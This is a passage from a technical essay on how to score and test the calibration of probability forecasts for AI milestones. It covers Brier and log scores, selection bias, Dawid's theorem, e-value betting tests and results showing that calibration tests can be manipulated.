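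An organiser who chooses the cap after seeing the outcomes can decide which forecaster wins. Announcing the cap in advance prevents this, but any cap still erases differences below it. If the cap is 1%, forecasts of 0%, 0.1% and 1% all get the same score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% can still get the best expected score by reporting 0.1%, but would do equally well by reporting 0% or 1%.

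Some cap on extreme forecasts makes sense, even a self-imposed one, because organisers sometimes settle questions wrongly and the rules can produce a "yes" that nobody intended. If that happens to one question in 500, a forecast of 0.01% may be accurate for the technology but too low for the outcome the organiser records.

### Brier or log?

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argues that meteorologists should stop using the score. In his example, an event has a 10% chance, one forecaster always states 0% and another always states 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1000 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better score. Jewson thinks this ranking is plainly wrong, because that forecaster is proved wrong one time in ten, while the other's figure is only somewhat too high. Similarly, if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0%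 beats a forecast of 1 in 400. Serafini and colleagues state the general rule that, for any event with less than a 50% chance, 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

Jewson presents this as an appeal to intuition, and the intuition is stronger for some uses of a forecast than for others. Suppose a precaution costs a fraction *t* of the damage it would prevent, so it is worth taking when the probability of the damage is above *t*. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the forecast leads to the wrong decision only for people whose *t* lies between 0.1% and 1%. Everyone else makes the same decision they would make if they knew the true probability.

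If we add up the expected losses from wrong choices over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with equal weight on each, the total equals half the extra Brier penalty. If the weight on each threshold is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) instead, the total equals the extra log penalty. So the Brier score suits forecasts that might inform decisions at any level of probability, and the log score suits forecasts for which many of the important decisions depend on very small or very large probabilities. For example, someone who would pay for safeguards against a dangerous AI capability once its probability reaches 0.5% needs to know whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. Serafini and colleagues similarly argue that, for earthquake alarms, the log score may be the right choice where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where it is less dangerous.

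*Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, a 2022 climate study, prefers the log score for rare events because it is more sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. It also criticizes the Brier score for depending on the probabilities given to outcomes that did not occur. MacKay illustrates this with an imaginary match that Brazil wins against Ghana. One forecaster gave 55% to a Brazil win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a loss, and another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score despite giving less probability to the actual result, because they spread the remaining probability more evenly.

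Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, uses this objection to help prove that only the log score meets three requirements. The score must be strictly proper, additive and local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what was observed.

Locality matters little for yes/no milestone questions. These questions have only two outcomes, so the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, and the Brazil problem cannot arise. Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the log and Brier scores always rank forecasters in the same order on a single two-outcome question. The rankings can differ when there are three or more outcomes, such as when forecasters predict which company will reach a milestone first.

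Additivity matters more, because forecasters often break a milestone into steps. The earlier example used forecasts of 60% for a capable model in time and 70% for its release. If both happen, the log penalties for the two steps are 0.51 and 0.36, which add up to the 0.87 penalty for a single forecast of 42%. The Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.25, but the penalty for the single forecast is 0.34. With the Brier score, an organiser can therefore change a forecaster's total by splitting a question, even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

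The log score also fits the standard method for updating trust in rival forecasters, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which their relative trust changes. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the log scores of the superforecasters and the domain experts differed by 1.32, the logarithm of the factor of 3.7 in the experts' favour. Bickel points out that no other score has this property in general.

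Supporters of the Brier score have asked for different properties. Bickel reports that Friedman wanted forecasters to score better whenever their stated probabilities were closer to their beliefs, by an ordinary measure of distance. Friedman proved that the Brier score works this way and conjectured that the log score does not. Selten wanted the expected loss to stay the same when the truth and the forecast are swapped, and showed that only the Brier score meets this condition among the three scores Bickel compares. Stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, and so does stating 1% when the truth is 0.1%. The corresponding log penalties are 0.0141 and 0.0067. Symmetry suits someone comparing two theories without knowing which is right, but is less suitable for someone who needs a warning and would be harmed more by an understated risk. *Contrasting Probabilistic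 Scoring Rules* (2011) describes a related symmetry, in which forecasts of 0% and 2% have equal expected Brier scores when the true probability is 1%.

The more practical complaint about the log score is that one event can dominate it. Serafini and colleagues mention this as a known problem with likelihood-based comparisons of earthquake forecasts. Suppose 200 milestones each have a true probability of 1%, and two of them happen. Forecaster A gives 1% to every milestone except one, which they consider nearly impossible and give 0.01%, and that milestone is one of the two that happen. Forecaster B gives 3% to all 200.

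| Total penalty | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log, all 200 questions | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| Log, without the 0.01% question | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| Brier, all 200 questions | 2.00 | 2.06 |

B has the better log score because of a single question, on which A gave odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 against the event and lost. The case for penalizing A so heavily is convincing if the event clearly took place, but much weaker if the outcome depended on which software the testers ran or how they treated cheating, as it did for some of the AI milestones described earlier.

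For rare milestones, the log score is the better main measure because forecasts of 0.1% and 1% can get very different log scores even when their Brier scores are nearly the same. But anyone who uses it should recalculate the ranking without the most heavily penalised question, because if the order changes, the ranking depends on one observation.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. According to Serafini and colleagues, one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake in the area in the days before it struck was about 1 in 1,000. The earthquake alone cannot show that this figure was wrong. To judge it, someone would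 have to look at all the other times and places with a similar figure, including the forgotten ones, which are nearly all of them.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if the public examines forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from always predicting one. When the event in a yes/no question happens, the Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² and the log penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the stated probability. Both penalties shrink as *q* rises. Among the events that happened, someone who always said 5% therefore scores better than someone who correctly said 1%, and someone who always said 100% scores better than both.

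Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, such as one might use for economic growth or wind speed. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution. The "extremist" had the same knowledge as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The average log scores, calculated from probability densities, were:

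| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist, whose forecasts are always too high by the same amount, scores by far the worst overall but best on the largest outcomes. An outcome is usually among the largest partly because its unpredictable part happened to be high, so even a perfect forecast will tend to fall below it, and the extremist's constant error looks like foresight. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster scores best even on extreme cases when outcomes are highly predictable, so the problem is most severe when outcomes are hard to predict.

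Giving extra weight to the events that happened causes the same problem in a milder form. If an organiser multiplies the penalty by ten whenever the event happens, someone who believes 1% minimises their expected penalty by stating

10 × 0.01/(10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 9.2%.

The score is no longer proper, whichever of the two it was based on.

The remedy is to fix the set of questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and then to score all of them. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, adds that evaluators should group cases by forecast, as a reliability diagram does, and never by outcome. Tichy's clearest example of the opposite mistake comes from a supermarket. A good forecast of average daily sales is above zero for every item, so the items that sold nothing on a given day all had forecasts that were too high, and no improvement in the forecasts could change that.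 (For forecasts of full distributions, Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scores that emphasise the extremes without discarding the ordinary cases.)

Counting correct answers can make a skilled forecaster look worse than one who always predicts that nothing will happen. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, retell the story of John Finley, a US Army sergeant who issued 2,803 tornado predictions in the spring of 1884. He was right 96.6% of the time, but critics noticed that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always said "no tornado". Yet Finley had skill. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, about 15 times as many as chance would produce. Proper scores can show this skill once the predictions are expressed as probabilities. Replacing his warnings with 28% and his other predictions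 with 0.85%, the tornado frequencies in his own record, gives an average Brier score of 0.0153, which is better than the 0.0179 from stating the base rate every time.

### Choosing the questions

People often compile lists of AI milestones after a surprise. This has the same effect as putting a penalty on the wrong outcome, which people rarely do deliberately. Suppose forecasters gave 1% to each of 1,000 milestones and were perfectly calibrated, so 10 happened. A writer who looks back at the year will probably remember all 10, since each made news, but perhaps only one in ten of the others. The list then has 10 events and 99 non-events, a frequency of 9.2%, the same as with the tenfold weight. The forecasts appear to have been too low by a factor of nine.

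An evaluator can correct a list that omits some of the milestones that did not happen if they know what fraction it includes. Suppose 1% of all milestones happened, and the list includes all of those but only one in ten of the rest. Counting each of the rest ten times restores the 1% frequency. Usually nobody knows the fraction, because nobody recorded the forgotten milestones. It is safer to use a list published before the outcomes were known, such as the full set of questions from a tournament, and to leave out anything added later because it had become interesting.

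*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* warns that Good Judgment Open users, who choose their own questions, can get better (lower) Brier scores by picking easy ones. Rare events make this very easy, because a forecaster who gives the true probability expects a Brier score of 0.24 on events with a 40% chance but only 0.0099 on events with a 1% chance. A fair comparison of two forecasters therefore needs questions that both of them answered.

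Benchmark designers often keep the problems that current models fail, which can make a model's starting score too low. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 candidate problems on a model that cannot solve half of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. The model fails about 750, which become the benchmark, so its starting score is 0%. On a second run, the same model would solve about 125 of the 750, or 17%. Rerunning the model would therefore meet a milestone of "at least 15% by the end of the year" without any progress in AI, and a forecaster who extrapolated from 0% would seem to have missed a breakthrough. The designer can avoid this by testing the model again after choosing the problems and publishing the new score as the starting point.

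Choosing hard benchmarks for a forecasting tournament is less of a problem than choosing benchmarks after the results are known. The organisers select them by their current scores, which forecasters can see and allow for, though the results may not apply to other benchmarks. If a sceptic waits until December and lists only the benchmarks that models still fail, every question will have settled "no" and a forecast of 0% will score best. An enthusiast could make 100% score best by listing only the benchmarks that models mastered that same year.

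Deadlines can bias the set of settled questions even when the organisers fixed the questions in advance. A question about whether a model will reach a score by a given date can settle "yes" as soon as one does, but it usually cannot settle "no" until the date has passed. Suppose 100 such questions have a two-year deadline and a true probability of 10% each, and the events are spread evenly over the two years. After one year, about five questions will have settled, all of them "yes". Someone who scored only those questions would find that every event forecast at 10% had happened. Analysts can avoid this by leaving early "yes" results out of the score until the deadline has passed.

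## Calibration tests that do not need a stable process

Some calibration tests check whether each probability was right given what the forecaster knew when stating it. They work even if every milestone had a different probability, and they do not require the pattern of forecasts and outcomes to stay the same across models, as applying an old reliability curve to the next model does. Their main condition is that nobody uses the outcomes to choose which forecasts to test.

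### Dawid's theorem

These tests go back to a theorem that Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). In the theorem's setting, a forecaster states a probability each day for an event on the next day, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. An analyst picks some of the days as a test set, by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome. The theorem says that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain that the average forecast and the frequency of events in the test set will converge if the set grows without limit.

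In symbols, let *p*ᵢ be the forecast for case *i* and *y*ᵢ the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Let *ξ*ᵢ be 1 if the analyst includes the case and 0 otherwise. Then, with probability 1 under the forecaster's own beliefs,

Σ *ξ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *ξ*ᵢ − Σ *ξ*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *ξ*ᵢ → 0 as Σ *ξ*ᵢ → ∞.

The proof does not require stationarity because it uses only the fact that the difference *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ has an expected value of zero when *p*ᵢ is the right probability given the past. This holds for both a 2% forecast before a release and a 30% forecast after it. Dawid divides the first selected difference by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, then adds the results. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and no difference has a variance above ¼. The variance of the sum is therefore at most ¼(1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …), or about 0.41, however many cases there are. A sum of this kind converges to a finite value,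 and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the differences goes to zero.

The proof fails if the analyst chooses cases by outcome, because the selected differences no longer have an expected value of zero. For example, an analyst who includes only cases where the event happened will find a frequency of 100%, whatever the forecasts were.

Apart from that restriction, the analyst can choose any test set, which makes the theorem much more demanding than an ordinary reliability diagram. Dawid considers a forecaster who has seen *r* events in *n* cases and gives an event in the next case a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). These forecasts will match the overall frequency in almost any sequence, including one where events come in runs. But if the analyst tests only the cases that directly follow an event, the runs will make events more frequent than forecast.

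Under the theorem, a forecaster with consistent beliefs must give zero probability to being badly calibrated in the long run, although real forecasters often are. Dawid found this troubling. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that such beliefs would have to cover every future discovery and the forecaster's response to it, which is more than anyone can work out. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one. Anyone with 20 settled milestones therefore needs a test designed for a finite record.

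### A test for a finite record

In 1993 Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid built such a test from the same differences, and Lai and colleagues restate it. If the forecasts are right, each difference *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ has mean zero and variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The differences are uncorrelated, since each has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier ones were, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives

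*Z* = Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / √Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where both sums run over the test set. With enough cases, *Z* has approximately a standard normal distribution.

Suppose a forecaster gave 5% to each of 20 milestones and four of them happened. The expected number of events was one, so *Z* = (4 − 1)/√(20 × 0.0475) = 3.08. A standard normal variable is at least that large about one time in 1,000, so the forecasts look very bad. But if the milestones are independent and each has a 5% chance, the exact probability of four or more events is 0.016, about 15 times as high. The normal approximation fails because the number of events can rise well above its expected value of one but cannot fall far below it. The usual correction for whole-number counts gives 0.005, about a third of the exact probability.

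The exact calculation is therefore much safer when few events are expected, and it is easy even when the forecasts differ. The analyst adds one milestone at a time. If the added milestone has forecast probability *p*, the new chance of *k* events is *p* times the old chance of *k* − 1 events plus (1 − *p*) times the old chance of *k* events.

This calculation is exact only if the forecaster would have stated the same probabilities whatever happened earlier. Someone who would have raised their forecasts after an early event has a different chance of reaching four events, and that chance depends on forecasts they may never have stated. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), argue that a check should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. Significance levels usually break this rule, but some nearly satisfy it in large samples. One such test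 fixes a large number *B* in advance and runs until the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) reaches it, so that the variance is nearly the same whatever the forecaster does. This takes a long time for rare milestones, since even a *B* of only 5 requires 106 forecasts of 5% or 506 forecasts of 1%.

### Betting against the forecaster

Betting avoids both the normal approximation and the need to know forecasts that nobody stated. Suppose a sceptic starts with $1 and suspects that milestones given 5% really happen 20% of the time. The sceptic bets all their money on each milestone in turn, at odds the forecaster should consider fair:

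- if the milestone happens, the money is multiplied by 0.20/0.05 = 4
- if it does not, the money is multiplied by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842

If 5% is right, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to gain. The sceptic's money is an e-value. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define this as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The hypothesis here is that each probability was right given the past, and a large e-value is evidence against it. After 20 milestones, the results are:

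| Events in 20 | Sceptic's money | Exact chance of at least this many events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.03 | 1 |
| 1 | $0.15 | 0.64 |
| 2 | $0.73 | 0.26 |
| 3 | $3.40 | 0.075 |
| 4 | $16 | 0.016 |
| 5 | $78 | 0.003 |

The factor by which the bet multiplies the money is also a likelihood ratio, since four events in 20 are 16 times as probable if each has a 20% chance as if each has a 5% chance. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 may merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

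For a test at the 5% level, the threshold is $20. To see why, suppose the sceptic plans to stop as soon as they have $20. If the forecasts are right, the game is fair and no plan for stopping can raise the expected amount above $1. A chance of more than 5% of ever reaching $20 would make the expected amount more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, so the chance is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. This result, known as Ville's inequality, allows an analyst to look at the evidence after every model release and stop at any time.

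Ordinary tests reject correct forecasts too often when they are repeated as results arrive. Suppose an analyst applies an exact test at the 5% significance level after each milestone settles and stops at the first significant result. A forecaster who correctly gives each milestone a 5% chance would fail about 10% of the time within 20 milestones, and the risk would keep growing. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) found a similar problem in simulations of common tests for comparing forecasters, which had error rates of up to 15% instead of 5%.

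A test that can be stopped at any time generally needs stronger evidence to reject the forecasts. Four events are significant in the exact test, with a probability of 0.016, but leave the sceptic with $16, which is too little to reject the forecasts. Depending on the order of the outcomes, the sceptic can still have had enough earlier. If the fourth event was the 18th milestone, the sceptic had $23 at that point and could have rejected the forecasts then, even though two non-events afterwards would reduce the money to $16.

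The result also depends on which probability the sceptic bets on. With the same four events in 20 milestones, a sceptic who bet on 10% would end with $6.70, and one who bet on 50% would end with $0.35. *The Language of Betting* recommends calculating beforehand what a bet would typically return if the sceptic's own figure were right. For the 20% bet, this target is $16 after 20 milestones, so a sceptic hoping to reach $20 would need at least 22.

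A sceptic who does not know which figure to bet on can divide the dollar among several. Splitting it equally between 10%, 20% and 50% would have returned $7.80. The sceptic can also learn from earlier outcomes. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) do this for forecasts of whole distributions in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. They re-estimate the forecaster's error before each bet and hold back part of the money, because a sceptic who loses everything cannot win it back. *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (2012) applied a similar idea to the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain probabilities and reports that its strategy worked well against them. All these methods are valid as long as the sceptic fixes each bet before the outcome is known.

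### Milestones that settle together

So far, the milestones have settled one at a time. Now suppose one release settles four milestones, each forecast at 5%, and all four happen. A separate $1 bet on each milestone would return $4 per bet. Multiplying the four results would give 256, which would look like overwhelming evidence against the forecasts.

This multiplication is not valid because the four 5% forecasts are compatible with milestones that always happen or fail together. In that case the product would be 256 with probability 5% and 0.842⁴ = 0.50 otherwise, so its expected value would be 13.3. A sceptic who multiplied would appear, on average, to win heavily against good forecasts.

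The valid result is the average, 4, because an average of e-values has an expected value of at most 1 however the outcomes depend on each other. Vovk and Wang also proved that no valid rule that treats all the e-values alike gives stronger evidence than the average, except when the rule's result and the average are both 1 or less and therefore useless.

The sceptic can still multiply the averages across releases if the forecaster makes new forecasts after each release's milestones are settled. If one milestone in four happens at each of three releases, the average at each release is (4 + 3 × 0.842)/4 = 1.63, and the product is 4.3.

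Averaging does not use what the forecaster believes about how the milestones are related. To test those beliefs as well, an analyst can decide in advance to summarise each release by one number, such as how many of the four milestones it reaches. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) does this for maps of wind speed over Europe. It reduces each map to simple quantities, such as its average or variance, and tests the forecasts of each with e-values.

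For milestones, the forecaster would have to state a probability for each possible number reached. If they gave each of the four milestones a 5% chance and treated them as independent, the probability of all four happening would be 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If all four then happened, that joint forecast would be almost impossible to defend, but each 5% forecast might still have been reasonable.

### Forecasts that overlap

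A similar problem arises when a forecaster makes new forecasts before the old ones have settled, because even a perfect forecaster's errors can then be correlated. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) simulated forecasts that were reliable by construction, so their histograms should have been flat. The histogram was much more uneven for forecasts made ten steps ahead than for those made one step ahead.

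Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to a new milestone every quarter, and each forecast settles a year later. Three years of settled forecasts give 12 outcomes. Four consecutive milestones happen because of a single strong release, and the other eight do not. Multiplying all 12 results gives 4⁴ × 0.842⁸ = 65, far above the threshold of 20. But the forecaster stated the probabilities for all four of those milestones before the release.

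Arnold and colleagues correct for this by dividing the forecasts into series that do not overlap. If outcomes arrive *h* steps after the forecasts, there are *h* series, and the evidence is

*e* = (1/*h*) × (product for series 1 + … + product for series *h*).

Here *h* is 4, so the first series contains the first, fifth and ninth forecasts. Each series has one event and two non-events, so each product is 4 × 0.842² = 2.8. The average is therefore also 2.8, which is very little evidence compared with the apparently strong 65.

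Looking at any time is also harder with overlapping forecasts, because a sceptic may decide to stop after seeing news about bets that are still open. Arnold and colleagues describe three remedies:

- **Wait for the open bets.** A sceptic who decides to stop must include the next *h* − 1 results, which are three in this example.
- **Count the open bets at their worst possible result.** Each series has at most one open bet, so this multiplies the evidence by 0.842 here.
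- **Raise the threshold.** The sceptic averages the highest value each series has reached and compares it with 20 × 2.718 × ln *h*, which is 75 for *h* = 4 and 135 for *h* = 12.

Arnold and colleagues warn that the second remedy can be very conservative. It still suits bets that rare milestones will happen more often than forecast, because each non-event costs only 16% of the money. It costs a sceptic who thinks a 5% forecast is too high and bets that the probability is 1% much more, because an event would leave only a fifth of the money.

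These complications arise because each series is a fair game only for someone who follows that series' own schedule. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) study the general problem of combining evidence based on different information. They pass the evidence through functions called adjusters before averaging it, and prove that this step is in a certain sense necessary.

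AI questions have different deadlines, so they rarely form neat series. A simpler plan is to collect a new batch of forecasts after each release, average the results within each batch, and multiply the averages of two batches only if the forecaster made the second batch after the first had settled. This wastes some forecasts but avoids having to estimate how the outcomes are correlated.

### Errors in opposite directions

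All of these tests can miss errors in opposite directions if the analyst looks only at the total. The forecaster in the earlier example gave every milestone a 10% chance, and 2 of 100 happened before a release and 18 of 100 after it. *Z* is zero over all 200 milestones, but −2.67 before the release and +2.67 after it.

Dawid and Vovk note that results from separate test sets can count as independent, so an analyst who fixed the dividing line in advance can add the squares of those results. The sum here is 14.2. If the forecasts were right, two such squares would total at least that much only 0.08% of the time.

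Betting can reveal the first error while it is happening. Suppose the milestones settle one at a time and the stated probability is 10%. The sceptic splits $1 equally between a bet on 5% and a bet on 20%. By the time of the release the sceptic has $25, enough to reject the forecasts. If the same bets continue to the end of the record, less than one cent remains, because after the release the forecasts are wrong in the other direction. An analyst who checked only at the end would therefore have missed the problem.

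Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, monitored monthly inflation forecasts from several statistical models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration usually failed during particular episodes, and tests on the full record often missed these failures. One family of models was badly overconfident during the financial crisis in the United States and during the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Simpler methods, such as assuming no change, were generally well calibrated.

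Errors in low and high forecasts made at the same time can also cancel out. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is popular in medicine, checks for such errors by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing the expected and observed numbers of events in each. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) proposes a version that uses e-values and replaces the bins with the kind of rising curve described earlier for reliability diagrams. In theory, an ideal version of this new test can detect almost any departure from calibration, but only with enough data.

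### When a test finds nothing

With 20 milestones at 5%, the exact test rejects the forecasts if four or more events happen. If the true rate is 10%, twice the forecast, the test rejects only 13% of the time. Even if the true rate is 20%, it misses the error about 41% of the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Bröcker needed far more data in his simulations, where 730 yes/no forecasts gave his test a reasonable chance of detecting a reliability error of about 3%.

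The 20% bet is no better at detecting a twofold error. If the true rate is 10%, the sceptic's money tends to shrink, because 20% is further from 10% than 5% is by the log score. A sceptic who bet on exactly 10% would gain on average, but would typically need about 145 independent milestones to reach $20.

A sceptic's losing bet is not evidence that the forecaster was right. If none of the 20 milestones happens, a sceptic who bet on 20% against the forecaster's 5% is left with 3 cents of each dollar, because that outcome is 31 times as likely under 5% as under 20%. But it is also 2.3 times as likely under 1% as under 5%. *The Language of Betting* concludes that a sceptic who loses should try a different bet next time.

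### Testing for slow adjustment

A sceptic can design bets to test for one suspected fault. For example, many people suspect that forecasters adjust too slowly after a surprising model release. To test this, the sceptic might bet on every forecast made within 60 days of a release that scored higher than the forecaster expected, and on no others, much as Dawid tested only the cases that followed an event. The evidence stays the same when the sceptic makes no bet.

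*Bet on Features* (2026), which tests forecasts of quantiles, gives a general way to write such bets. For a milestone, each result multiplies the money by

1 + *λ*(*y* − *p*),

where the sceptic sets *λ* before the outcome, using anything already known. Betting on 20% against a stated 5% means setting *λ* to 3.16, and *λ* = 0 means no bet. The paper also explains that calibration given a feature, such as a recent release, is a stricter requirement than calibration overall, where opposite errors can cancel.

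Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% probability to each milestone after a surprising release, when the true rate is 30%. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster using a probability of 30%. Each event doubles the sceptic's money, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.82. If four of ten such milestones happen, the sceptic has $5. Reaching $20 would typically take about 42 independent milestones, or many years if each release supplied only one.

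Slow adjustment is easier to detect with events that the forecaster considers about 50% likely. Before each release, the forecaster could state a median for the new model's score on a fixed benchmark, meaning they think the score is equally likely to land above or below it. Dawid shows that if the forecaster learns each score before stating the next median, the above-or-below results should behave like independent coin tosses, even if the scores themselves rise steeply. If the forecaster adjusts too slowly to faster progress, one score after another will land above its median.

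The sceptic can bet as if there were an 80% chance that each score will fall on the same side of the median as the previous one. A win multiplies the money by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4. Seven wins in a row turn $1 into about $27, and if the 80% is right, reaching $20 typically takes about 16 releases. The sceptic has to decide in advance which releases count, because adding one after seeing its score would bias the test. The benchmark's harness and budget must also stay the same, since a change in either can raise a score by itself.

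## Comparing forecasters

Good calibration does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the events. Suppose it rains every second day, and three people forecast the rain:

| Forecaster | On dry days | On rainy days | Reliability term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful than the first, who is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use an example like this to introduce a theorem they had published in 1998. The theorem shows that a forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing how often it rains, which the first forecaster had to know.

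### Calibration without knowledge

The theorem has four premises:

- In each round the forecaster states a probability from a fixed list, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and then learns the outcome.
- The forecaster may choose the probability at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between 40% and 50%.
- The outcomes can follow any sequence. An opponent may even choose them, knowing the forecaster's method and all earlier forecasts, but not the current random draw.
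- The measure of calibration is the reliability term.

Under these conditions, some forecasting method will almost certainly bring the reliability term close to zero in the long run, whatever the outcomes are.

The random draw is essential because an opponent who could predict each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 percentage points from the event's observed frequency at that forecast, and the reliability term would be at least 0.25.

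The proof treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to keep the reliability term low and an opponent tries to make it high. If the opponent has to reveal their strategy, but not how its random choices will turn out, the forecaster can calculate the probability of the event in each round and state the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. In a long enough record, the expected reliability term of these forecasts is at most 1/*k*. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a forecaster who may randomise can guarantee the same result without seeing the opponent's strategy. So there is a random method that keeps the expected reliability term at or below 1/*k* against every sequence, even if the forecaster has no information about the process.

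This guarantee is weak for short records. With *k* = 10, it limits the reliability term only to 0.1, which is 25 times that of the forecaster in the 100-milestone example. The proof also needs a record much longer than *k*³ = 1,000 rounds. Other methods may do better, but they also need each outcome before the next forecast, and AI forecasters with many open questions can't wait for that. These forecasters can pass a calibration check more easily by giving every question a low probability, because a short record seldom reveals the error.

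The theorem also does not guarantee resolution, since a forecaster who always says 50% can be calibrated without having any. An analyst can apply a stricter test by checking calibration on selected rounds, as Dawid did. If two dry days always alternate with two wet ones, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall but fails on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains on those days.

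A forecaster can meet even this demand without prior knowledge. Foster and Vohra report a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomising forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every selection of rounds that a computer program could make from past outcomes. Such a forecaster would learn the two-day pattern and so gain some resolution. But the result guarantees only that the forecasts will look right in retrospect. The forecaster would not know that a company had just finished training a much stronger model, because past outcomes would not reveal it.

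### Tests that a forecaster can manipulate

Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem also affects tests with a fixed number of rounds. Suppose a test uses only the stated forecasts and the outcomes, and has at least a 95% chance of passing anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever the true process is. Then someone who knows the test but not the process can randomise their forecasts so that they also have at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence of outcomes. For example, a single-round test that rarely rejects the truth must accept a forecast of 50% whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the event can pass by saying 50%.

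Betting tests have the same weakness. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) proves that a randomising forecaster who knows the sceptic's strategy can almost surely keep the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich.

Suppose a sceptic buys a bet that pays $1 if the event happens whenever the forecast is below 30%, and sells one otherwise, at the price the forecast implies. The forecaster can toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 29.9% and 30%. If the event happens, the sceptic wins 70.1 cents at 29.9% or loses 70 cents at 30%. If it does not, the sceptic loses 29.9 cents or wins 30 cents. Either way, the sceptic gains only 0.05 cents on average, even though the forecaster has no idea whether the true probability is 3% or 90%.

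Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, consider the problem of hiring an expert when the test of the expert's forecasts can be manipulated. Suppose the expert receives $100 for the forecasts but must pay $1,000 if the test rejects them. If the test rejects true probabilities at most 5% of the time, an informed expert can expect to earn at least $50. An ignorant expert who knows how to manipulate the test can expect the same, so a penalty high enough to deter the ignorant expert might also deter the informed one.

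They also constructed a test that nobody can manipulate in this way. The forecaster must submit in advance a probability for the next event after every possible history, and the test uses predictions for histories that never occurred. This breaks Dawid and Vovk's principle of judging only the forecasts actually issued, and it requires far more than AI forecasters normally provide. Foster and Vohra note that a related test, which can announce a failure after finitely many rounds, may take extremely long to expose an ignorant forecaster.

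Manipulating a test may be too difficult in practice. Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which ordinary computers probably can't do efficiently. There is also little reason to suspect AI forecasters of running algorithms designed to manipulate tests. The theorems matter more as a warning that passing a test does not prove knowledge.

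### Two forecasters on the same questions

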